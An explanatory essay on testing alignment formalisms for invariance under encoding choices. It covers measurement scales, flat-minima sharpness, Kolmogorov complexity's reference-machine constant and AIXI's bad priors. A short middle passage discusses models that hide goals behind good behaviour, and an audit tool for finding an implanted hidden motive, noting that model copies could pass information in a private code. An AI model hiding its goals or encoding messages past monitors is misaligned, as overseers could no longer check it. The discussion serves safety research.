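# Invariance to arbitrary encoding choices as a test for alignment formalisms

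## What does it mean for a definition to depend on its encoding?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Its researchers write mathematical definitions and models, called formalisms, for informal notions such as goal, simplicity and deception. Writing a formalism requires choosing conventions, such as a programming language, a numbering of formulas or a set of axes. These conventions make up the formalism's encoding. Some of these choices don't affect the result, but when one determines it, the definition measures the convention as well as, or instead of, the notion its author intended.

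Temperature is a familiar example. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°, and the ratio is 1.36. "Twice as hot" therefore depends on the scale, though 20°C is warmer than 10°C on both scales. In Kelvin the ratio is about 1.035, and only this ratio is physically meaningful, because the Kelvin scale has a physical zero.

### Meaningfulness in measurement theory

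The general idea came out of a dispute about whether anyone can measure human sensation. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and its 19 members still disagreed when they filed their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by sorting scales according to which changes to their numbers preserve the information they represent.

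| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Example | Statistic that becomes legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers of football players | number of cases |
| Ordinal | any change that preserves order | hardness of minerals | median |
| Interval | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | Celsius, Fahrenheit | mean |
| Ratio | *x* → *ax*, with *a* positive | length, weight | coefficient of variation |

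Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Converting one to the other means multiplying and then adding a constant. The addition moves the zero point, so the ratios between temperatures change.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into a definition: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every admissible change of scale. In one of their examples, today's maximum is 110°F and yesterday's was 100°F, a ratio of 1.10. In centigrade the ratio is 1.15, so the claim "the ratio is 1.10" is meaningless. Ratios of *differences*, however, are the same on both scales. With maxima of 60, 79 and 99°F on three successive days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or centigrade, because subtraction removes the additive constant *b* and division removes the multiplier *a*.

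Naming the scale makes a statement precise but does not remove its dependence on the scale. Suppes and Zinnes considered naming the scale, as in "The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit." This statement is certainly true or false, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish the Fahrenheit scale from the centigrade scale, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. Likewise, defining a formalism "relative to a fixed programming language" makes the definition precise, but it still depends on which language is chosen.

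R. Duncan Luce and Louis Narens later restated meaningfulness in terms of symmetry. In their version, a relation is meaningful if it stays the same under every mapping of the measured structure onto itself that preserves that structure. Every version of the idea has limits. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) points out that a meaningful statement can be false or useless. A definition of "goal" could likewise be the same in every encoding and still be a bad definition.

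### The test, and a worked case

Applied to a formalism, the test goes like this:

1. Name the informal notion that the definition should capture.
2. List the conventions in the definition, including any that its author left unstated.
3. Say which changes of convention should not matter, and on what principle. These are the admissible re-encodings.
4. Apply them to everything the definition takes as input.
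5. Compare the verdicts before and after.

If the verdicts agree, the definition is invariant under those re-encodings.

Machine learning has a well-documented example of a definition that depends on its encoding. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. A minimum of the loss is *flat* if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. Many researchers have held that networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on data they have not seen. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) in effect tested whether flatness is invariant to arbitrary encoding choices.

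Dinh and colleagues re-encode a network by rescaling its weights. A rectifier unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying the weights going into a layer of these units by α and dividing the weights coming out by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a network with one rectifier unit, one weight in (*u*) and one weight out (*v*) can be trained to output 1 when the input is 1. Its squared error is (*uv* − 1)². The settings *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and *u* = 10, *v* = 0.1 both have zero error and give the same output for every input, but the steepest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent with arbitrarily large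 curvature.

They also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. The same rescaling shows that this volume is infinite at every minimum (leaving aside networks with a layer of all-zero weights). Rescaling therefore doesn't change this measure, but since its value is the same at every minimum, it cannot separate good minima from bad.

One repair is to define the measure on the whole family of equivalent weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) does this for a flatness measure on classifiers. Adding the same vector to every row of the final weight matrix shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can push the raw measure towards infinity. Taking the measure's smallest value over all the equivalent matrices fixes this, whereas rescaling it by a single number almost never does. Another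 repair starts from step 2, where "small changes to the weights" presupposes an unstated convention for measuring distance between weight settings. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reviews work that achieves invariance by making the measure of distance explicit and having it change along with the weights.

Flatness may still be useful. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that later studies kept finding a link between flat minima and generalisation, though it also describes synthetic tasks where sharp and flat models both generalise perfectly. An encoding-dependent number can predict well as long as everyone uses similar encodings. Stevens made a similar concession about psychologists who average ordinal data, a practice he considered strictly improper but often useful. Dinh and colleagues rule out the stronger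 claim that these measures of flatness explain generalisation on their own, since one can change the measures at will without affecting how the network generalises.

### Which changes should not matter?

Step 3 is the hard one, and calculation does not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that the philosopher David Miller used to challenge the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to Theory A, it is not hot, but rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Theory C gets all three wrong. We can also describe the weather by keeping the word "hot" and replacing the other two with "minnesotan", which means hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan", which means hot if and only if windy. The truth is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Theory A becomes not hot, not minnesotan and not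 arizonan, which is three mistakes. Theory C becomes not hot, but minnesotan and arizonan, which is only one.

Logic does not favor the original vocabulary, even if the new words seem contrived, because "rainy" can itself be defined as "hot if and only if minnesotan". Defenders of closeness to truth can still reply in two ways. They can hold that some predicates match real divisions in nature, but then somebody has to find out which ones do. Or they can deny that the two vocabularies express the same propositions, but then researchers who start from different vocabularies may have no common measure of progress. Either reply narrows the class of admissible re-encodings and gives a reason for doing so, which is all that step 3 requires. Some narrowing is unavoidable. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* proves that a method of probabilistic inference that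 had to be invariant under every change of representation could conclude little beyond what logic already entails.

### Exact, bounded and eventual invariance

The ratio of temperature differences is exactly invariant: it is the same number on every admissible scale. Formalisms in alignment seldom do that well.

A weaker guarantee is that a re-encoding changes the result by at most a fixed amount. The standard example is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by no more than a constant that does not depend on the string. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the constant. If the constant is 500 bits and the shortest programs for two hypotheses differ by 20 bits, the guarantee does not settle which hypothesis is simpler.

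Suppes and Zinnes sketched an earlier version of bounded invariance. If two scales fix their numbers only to within errors ε and δ, the claim that one quantity is exactly α times the other, *f*(*a*) = α*h*(*a*), is no longer meaningful, but the claim that the two sides differ by at most ε + αδ is. They also show that there may be no such bound. If three objects have the values 1, 1.5 and 3, and an experimenter can only tell which of two gaps between them is larger, the third value could be any number above 2, even with the first two fixed.

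Invariance in the limit of unlimited data or time is weaker still. Suppose two statisticians study a bent coin whose probability of heads is *p*. One starts by treating all values of *p* as equally likely, and the other does the same for *p*². Before any toss, the first puts the chance of heads at 1/2 and the second at 2/3. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, their estimates are 0.696 and 0.699, and more tosses will bring them closer. Eventual agreement is enough for someone who can wait, but it doesn't much help a system that has to act on its first estimate, or whose first action cuts off the data that would have corrected it.

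### Results that should change with the encoding

A changed result is not always a failure. When a thermometer reading of 20 becomes 68, nothing has gone wrong. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, separate the two cases with vocabulary from physics. A quantity such as electric charge is *invariant*, because it has the same value whichever way one draws the axes. The *x* component of a velocity changes when the axes turn, but it changes by a known rule, and physicists call a law *covariant* if its outputs follow its inputs in this way. The check is whether converting the inputs and then computing gives the same answer as computing first and then converting:

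*f*(convert(*x*)) = convert(*f*(*x*)).

Invariance is the special case in which the conversion on the right does nothing. If a formalism returns a program or a direction in space rather than a yes or no, step 5 has to compare the results after translation.

Villar and colleagues also point to a way to get step 4 wrong. Describing a protein in rotated axes cannot affect how it folds, but physically rotating the protein could if gravity matters, because gravity would not rotate with it. A re-encoding that leaves out a relevant quantity has the same effect as a real change. For example, if someone switches a thermostat's sensor to Fahrenheit but leaves the target at 20, the heating will stay off in a room at freezing point, because the sensor reads 32.

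### The concepts that alignment formalisms share

The thermostat is also a simple example of an *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the traditional model, in which the agent acts on its environment from outside, and surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it acts on. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action after each history of observations, such as "heat whenever the latest reading is below 20". A *reward function* gives a number to each step, for instance −1 for every minute the room is too cold. The agent is meant to maximise the sum of these numbers, usually with later ones discounted, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

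A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing any data. The two statisticians with the bent coin had different priors.

A *Turing machine*, Alan Turing's idealised computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A *universal* machine is a Turing machine that can produce the same output as any other, given a description of that machine and its input. It works like a programming language, with the descriptions as programs. There are infinitely many universal machines, and measuring a program's length requires choosing one, called the *reference machine*.

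A *formal proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. To reason about proofs inside arithmetic, logicians assign a number to every formula, which they can do in many ways.

### Why the stakes are higher in alignment

Confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit is easy to clear up because people designed both scales and published the conversion. A trained neural network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and it comes with no guide to interpreting them because nobody decided what each number should stand for.

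Researchers would like to check what a network is trying to do by examining its internals, since its behaviour may not tell them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may also serve bad goals. The same paper describes the evidence for deliberate scheming so far as limited and hard to interpret. This difficulty is partly a problem of definition, since two auditors who define "goal" differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

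*Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment needs definitions robust enough to withstand heavy optimisation. Its example is a device that leaks a radio signal. The designers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but an adversary still recovers information with more elaborate statistics. If they had required zero mutual information instead, the leak would have revealed nothing about the secret signals.

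Correlation fails here because it depends on an encoding, although the essay does not put it in these terms. Suppose a secret signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero. Relabelling the secret values as 0, 1 and 5, without changing the leak, makes the correlation nonzero, even though the leak gives away as much as before. Mutual information is about 0.92 bits under both labellings. The relabelling is admissible because an eavesdropper does not care what numbers the designers assigned to their signals.

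A commenter objected that no finite sample can establish that mutual information is exactly zero. The author replied that small errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere. If a proxy for the true objective is never off by more than ε, maximising the proxy gives a true value within 2ε of the maximum. By the same reasoning, a definition that is invariant only up to a bound may be good enough for practical use, provided the bound is small and holds in the situations that optimisation leads to.

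Developers already act on readings of networks' internals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a language model turns an internal state into English text and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the text. The two copies are trained together and rewarded for accurate rebuilding. Anthropic used the tool in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In a trial on a model with an implanted hidden motive, auditors who had the tool, but not the training data behind the motive, identified it 12 to 15% of the time, against less than 3% without the tool. Anthropic warns that the explanations are sometimes false and tries to corroborate them by other methods. That seems right for another reason too. Accurate rebuilding shows that the text carries the information, but the words may not carry it in their ordinary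 English sense, because any code that both copies used would score just as well.

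## Is any hypothesis simplest without a chosen programming language?

People often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Formalizing that preference requires a measure of simplicity. The usual measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis, which is invariant to the choice of programming language only up to a constant.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

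The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* on a reference machine *U* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*:

*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) = min{ |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity. In Python, `print("0"*1000000)` prints it with 18 characters, or 144 bits. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records.

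Hypotheses can have a complexity too, if each one is a program that computes probabilities for a sequence of observations. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a hypothesis whose shortest program has *n* bits a weight of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. These weights form the universal prior. Solomonoff induction updates them on the symbols seen so far, then predicts the next symbol by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. No algorithm can do this exactly, since that would require knowing which programs will ever print anything.

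### The invariance theorem

Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines. Because *U* is universal, there is a fixed string *v*, an interpreter for *V*'s language, such that *U*(*vp*) = *V*(*p*) for every program *p*. Solomonoff called this string the "translation instructions". Now take the shortest program for *x* on *V* and put *v* in front of it. The result is a program for *x* on *U*, so

*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) + |*v*|.

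The same argument works in the other direction, so if *c* is the length of the longer translator, the complexities on the two machines differ by at most *c* for every string.

The theorem puts no limit on *c*. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example with a string *s* of a million random bits. On a natural machine, *s* has a complexity of about a million. Müller then defines a bad machine that prints *s* when given the single bit 0 as its program. When the first bit is 1, it runs the natural machine on the rest of the program. The bad machine is universal, and *s* has a complexity of 1 on it. Programs for the natural machine need only one extra bit to run on the bad one, but a translator in the other direction has to contain *s*, so *c* is about a million. The probability of *s* is roughly 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup> on the natural machine and more than one half on the bad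 one.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and then look at longer strings, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero. But the difference can be as large as we like if we choose the machines after fixing the string. This second case applies to someone comparing two particular hypotheses.

Andrei Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick a reference machine without being arbitrary, but guessed that reasonable choices would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That would be accurate enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) note in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* that an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which by their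 rough analogy suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Languages designed to be tiny can have smaller constants. John Tromp built one on combinatory logic whose universal program takes 425 bits, though one standard inequality about the complexity of pairs still has a constant of 1,876 bits in it. Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, thought a careful construction might reduce the differences to a few hundred bits or even several tens. He added that hundreds may still be too many because complexity often appears in an exponent.

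### What a constant of 200 bits changes

Suppose the translators between *U* and *V* are each 200 bits long. On *U*, hypothesis A takes 1,000 bits and hypothesis B takes 1,100, so the prior odds favour A by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. On *V*, A still takes 1,000 bits but B takes 900, so the odds favour B by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. Changing the machine shifts the odds by a factor of 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. If A also took 200 more bits on *V*, the factor would be 2<sup>400</sup>, the largest shift possible with 200-bit translators.

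The same two priors can also be compared by how well they predict. A predictor's log loss on a symbol is −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits, where *q* is the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. Every program for *V* becomes a program for *U* with 200 extra bits in front, so *U*'s prior gives any sequence at least 2<sup>−200</sup> times the probability that *V*'s does. Taking logarithms, *U*'s total loss is at most 200 bits greater than *V*'s, however long the sequence. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.0002 bits per symbol.

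Both statements are true because the factor of 2<sup>200</sup> applies only once, while evidence can keep multiplying the odds. If B predicts every symbol with certainty and A gives each one a probability of 1/2, each symbol doubles the odds in favour of B, and 200 symbols cancel the shift.

But the bound covers only the total loss, which may all fall on one prediction. Suppose that A and B make identical predictions for half a million symbols and then contradict each other, like the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that they are "grue", Nelson Goodman's invented colour. The half million symbols don't change the odds between A and B. If B is true, and no third hypothesis matters, the predictor based on *U* gives the next symbol a probability of about 2<sup>−100</sup> and loses 100 bits on it, while the predictor based on *V* loses almost nothing. Averaged over a million symbols,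 the loss is 0.0001 bits per symbol. A low average doesn't help anyone who had to act on that one prediction, which is why the choice of machine causes more trouble for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions.

If a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data, then each universal prior's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1, so any two such priors eventually come to agree. The condition on the data is necessary. Sterkenburg notes that for any pair of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Even when the priors do come to agree, the emeralds example shows that there is no fixed limit on how long this takes.

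### Averaging over machines

Müller's bad machine looks contrived, and Müller tried to find a mathematical reason to ignore it, based on how hard machines are to emulate. The natural machine needs a million bits to emulate the bad one, while the bad machine needs only one bit to emulate the natural one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate. If so, one could weight each machine by how easily the others emulate it, and average the universal priors with those weights.

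The construction is a random walk over universal machines. After reading one bit of its program, a machine behaves like some other machine, and if the first machine was universal, at least one of its two possible successors is too. The walk starts at any universal machine and moves to a universal successor, chosen by coin toss if both are universal. The weights Müller wanted are a stationary distribution, probabilities that the walk leaves unchanged. Each machine's weight would be the long-run share of time the walk spends there, regardless of where it began.

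No such distribution exists. To prove it, Müller builds a series of universal machines *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>, *M*<sub>3</sub> and so on. *M*<sub>i</sub> reads *i* bits. If they are all zeros it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into *M*<sub>i+1</sub>. The chance of leaving the series at *M*<sub>i</sub> is therefore 2<sup>−*i*</sup>, and the chance of never leaving it is

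(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at *M*<sub>1</sub> has at least this chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can reach every other, the walk's long-run share of time at each machine is zero, so the weights are all zero and do not add up to 1. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

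A different proof shows more clearly what went wrong. It starts with any computable rule that shuffles the possible output strings, and applies that rule to the output of every machine. The shuffled machines emulate one another just as the originals did, so a machine and its shuffled copy must have the same weight. There are infinitely many shuffled copies, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Shuffling the outputs amounts to renaming the things that the strings describe. A renaming that swaps the million-bit string *s* with a very short string makes *s* simple and the short string complex, and the theory of computation gives no reason to reject that renaming.

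Müller also shows that some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one example, every machine in the set resets to a chosen universal machine whenever a chosen word appears in its program. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and shuffling the outputs of the whole set gives another, equally justified set with different probabilities. Müller argues from this that every other attempt to remove the constant must also fail. That conclusion assumes that every computable renaming is an admissible re-encoding. Someone with grounds for rejecting some renamings could avoid the conclusion, but those grounds would have to come from knowledge about the things named.

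One can also accept any weights rather than look for the right ones. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a hyperprior, a distribution over universal machines, on top of the ordinary universal priors and updates it on a dataset of many sequences, so the data affect how much weight each machine gets. Young proves that the resulting priors are exactly those of ordinary Solomonoff induction. One direction is easy, since a weighted average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average of the original hypotheses. The other direction shows that every ordinary universal prior can be written as an average over machines.

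So averaging over machines always gives the prior of some single machine. As in the usual guarantee, the total excess loss on a dataset is at most −log<sub>2</sub> of the hyperprior's weight on the machine that generated the dataset, and the average excess loss per sequence goes to zero as the dataset grows. If that weight is 2<sup>−200</sup>, the total excess loss can be as much as 200 bits. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

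### Which theorems survive a change of machine

Much of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity holds despite the additive constant that comes from the choice of programming language. Bauwens and colleagues call a result robust if it stays true when the complexity function changes by a bounded amount. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings of length up to *n* is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a term of order log *n*, which absorbs any constant.

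Other theorems become robust when restated slightly. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, but a bounded change to an uncomputable function could in principle make it computable. The usual proof establishes a robust version, that every function within a constant of the complexity is uncomputable. Likewise, for every *n*, some *n*-bit string has a complexity of at least *n*. This holds on every machine, but it fails if one subtracts a large enough constant from the complexity function. The weaker claim that some *n*-bit string has a complexity of at least *n* − *c*, for a fixed *c*, still holds and is usually enough.

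Some properties of complexity depend on the choice of universal machine. For example, some universal machines give every string an even complexity, and others give every string an odd one. Andrei Muchnik and Semen Positselsky found a more serious case for the version of complexity in which no program can be the beginning of another. On some universal machines, one can decide whether a program halts from the answers to a list of questions drawn up in advance, each about whether a certain string's complexity is at most a certain number. On other universal machines, this is impossible.

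The constant does real harm when complexity appears in an exponent, as Levin warned. Bauwens and colleagues discuss using complexity to prove that supposedly random data are not random. The evidence against chance is stronger when the event that occurred is simple as well as improbable, and they measure it with an effective *p*-value of

2<sup>complexity</sup> × probability.

An event with complexity 100 and probability 2<sup>−1000</sup> scores 2<sup>−900</sup>. Adding 200 bits to its complexity raises the score to 2<sup>−700</sup>, which is still overwhelming evidence. But a string of 1,000 supposed coin tosses with complexity 950 scores 2<sup>−50</sup>, less than one in a quadrillion. On a machine where the string takes 50 bits more, the score rises to 1 and the evidence disappears. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof for courts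 on any specific complexity function.

Mathematicians can sometimes use an arbitrary description language to prove a result that doesn't depend on it. One textbook proof shows that, among tournaments in which each of *n* players meets every other once, there is one with no group of more than about 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* players whose results put them in a consistent ranking. If every tournament had a larger group, one could use that group's ranking to describe any tournament in fewer bits than its list of results, and there are not enough short descriptions for that. The proof needs only one made-up description language, and the conclusion does not mention it. A conclusion of the form "hypothesis A is simpler than B", however, is still relative to the chosen language.

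### Could everyone agree on one machine?

Bauwens and colleagues note that choosing one language and always using it would give "*x* is simpler than *y*" an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning. Levin proposed a specific machine for this purpose and Gregory Chaitin proposed a version of the language LISP, but it seems that nobody else made essential use of either. Even if everyone used the same language, we would still need a reason why that language should determine what to believe.

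The mathematical case for the universal prior is that it eventually succeeds on every computable source of data. Sterkenburg argues that this holds equally for all universal priors, because each gives every hypothesis some weight. Short programs are not essential to this success, because biased coins can generate the same class of priors as fair ones. With biased coins, program length is no longer directly connected to probability. An argument for one particular machine must therefore rest on something else, and Sterkenburg suspects that it will turn out to be an argument for particular assumptions about the world. The same doubt applies to the claim that neural networks work well because they favour simple functions.

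Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept much of this. They concede that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, since there is always a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable. They ask what is accessible to a given observer instead of looking for absolute simplicity. They give a fixed universal machine an extra tape holding all the information the observer already has, which they call an information vantage point. For a computer with Internet access, for example, a short download command is a program for the whole of *Hamlet*.

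This shrinks the translators, because if the tape already holds an interpreter for some language, a program only has to give its address. The translator for Müller's bad machine doesn't shrink this way unless the observer already has the million-bit string. Ebtekar and colleagues then prove that, up to a constant that depends only on the fixed machine, another predictor can beat theirs only to the extent that its code adds to the tape's information about the data. This seems to me the most convincing principle available for choosing a machine, but it changes the question from which hypothesis is simplest to which is most accessible to a given observer. Two observers with different libraries can rank the same two hypotheses differently and both be right about accessibility. Some of the convention also remains in the library's layout, since a text at a short address counts as more accessible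 than one at a long address.

### What happens with computable approximations

Solomonoff induction is not computable, so its defenders recommend approximating it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. They answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing out that universal priors converge. The philosopher Sven Neth saw a dilemma here, which Sterkenburg endorses. Defenders cannot rely on both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

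Hilary Putnam argued that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built by working out the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gave no more than 1/2, so that the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol forever. Every computable approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore has patterns that it never learns, and these can differ between approximations. Two approximations may go on disagreeing indefinitely, even on data from a computable source. Sterkenburg adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limits, so the advice to approximate it rules out very little.

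In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how much accuracy an approximation can lose when the machine changes. They consider a predictor trained on sequences from many environments (processes that generate data), with the environments drawn from the universal prior of a machine *U*. Imperfect training leaves the predictor's expected log loss η bits above the ideal. Its extra squared error is also of order η when averaged over the training distribution of environments, but can be of order η/*w* in a single environment with prior weight *w*.

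A predictor can go badly wrong in a rare environment because training hardly penalises it there. Suppose some opening sequence has probability *q* in training, and the predictor guesses at random for the *N* symbols after it. This adds at most *qN* bits to the expected training loss. In an environment that always begins with that opening, the random guesses contribute *N*/2 to the squared error. If *q* is one in a billion, *N* can be a million without the added training loss exceeding η = 0.001.

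Changing the reference machine changes which environments are rare. If *c* bounds the difference in complexity between the two machines, Li and Teng show that the average extra error under the new machine's prior is at most of order

*c* + 4<sup>*c*</sup>η.

With perfect training, η is zero and only the harmless *c* remains. Otherwise, a constant of 10 bits multiplies η by about a million, and one of 200 bits multiplies it by 2<sup>400</sup>. These factors are upper limits, and most changes of machine may do much less damage. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though, because a new machine can give a one-bit program to an environment that was rare in training, which gives that environment a large weight in the average.

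## Why does an ideal agent depend on its reference machine more than an ideal predictor does?

Changing the reference machine adds at most a bounded amount to an ideal predictor's total loss, and more data usually make up for a bad choice. An agent has no such guarantee, because its actions determine which data it receives. With some reference machines, an ideal agent never takes the action that would show it was wrong.

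### AIXI and Legg-Hutter intelligence

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, in which environment ν has weight *w*<sub>ν</sub>, typically 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>. The weighted average of these environments is the universal mixture ξ. AIXI is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward in ξ.

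Let *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> *w*<sub>ν</sub> *V*<sub>ν</sub>(π).

AIXI maximises the Legg-Hutter score, provided that the agent and the score use the same reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence and AIXI as its upper bound, and gives their uncomputability as the main difficulty. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found another difficulty, which is that both AIXI and the score depend on the reference machine and no invariance theorem limits how much.

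### The indifference prior

The simpler of Leike and Hutter's two constructions uses an agent that has a lifetime of *m* steps and ignores all later rewards. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. They build a machine that reads the first *m* bits of every program as a key. If bit *t* of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions at step *t*, then passes the result to an ordinary universal machine.

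All keys are equally probable, and for every key on which action 0 leads to some outcome, there is another on which action 1 leads to it, so the expected rewards are the same whatever the agent does. Experience doesn't help, because each step uses a different bit of the key. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is easy to dismiss as unnatural because all its programs are longer than *m* bits and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

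### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, and it works for unlimited lifetimes too. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from π. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

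ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it counts as universal. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.)

If ε = 0.01, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the threat is real. An agent that departs from π therefore expects zero reward with a probability of about 99%. Otherwise it gets at most 1, so departing is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for π, since ν and ξ agree there. AIXI will follow π as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so, which is 1% of the maximum. If it has learned that the left button gives a reward of 0.02 at every step, it will keep pressing that button, even if the right button would give 1.

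Evidence never shifts these odds while the agent follows π. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Under π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the ratio is always 1 and the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million steps. One press of the right button would show which hypothesis is true, since any positive reward would refute ν, but the agent expects to lose nearly all its future reward if it presses that button.

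A predictor can't get stuck like this, because its next symbol arrives whatever it predicted. The hypotheses that emeralds are green and that they are "grue" also agree for a long time, but one of them fails when the date in the definition of "grue" arrives. An agent, however, can act so that it never makes the observation that would show which hypothesis is wrong. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, traced AIXI's difficulties to this difference between passive prediction and action, and proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. The result extends to any fixed prior.

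The dogmatic AIXI is a good predictor. While it follows π, its forecasts are identical to those of ξ, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. Its errors all concern what would happen if it acted differently, and bounds on prediction loss don't cover those errors.

### What happens to the intelligence measure

Discounting makes rewards in the distant future nearly worthless, so a dogmatic prior with a small enough ε can make AIXI imitate any computable policy until the remaining rewards are negligible. Some computable policies score close to the minimum of Υ, for example a lookup table that copies the first few thousand actions of an agent built to minimise reward. With a dogmatic prior for such a policy, AIXI also scores close to the minimum when Υ is defined using an ordinary reference machine.

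We can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure. AIXI on an ordinary machine takes some first action. We can give 99% of the measure's weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine puts the policy's score within ε of the maximum.

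Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If any two policies choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the second's. The first policy does better in that environment, so the second can't be at least as good in every environment.

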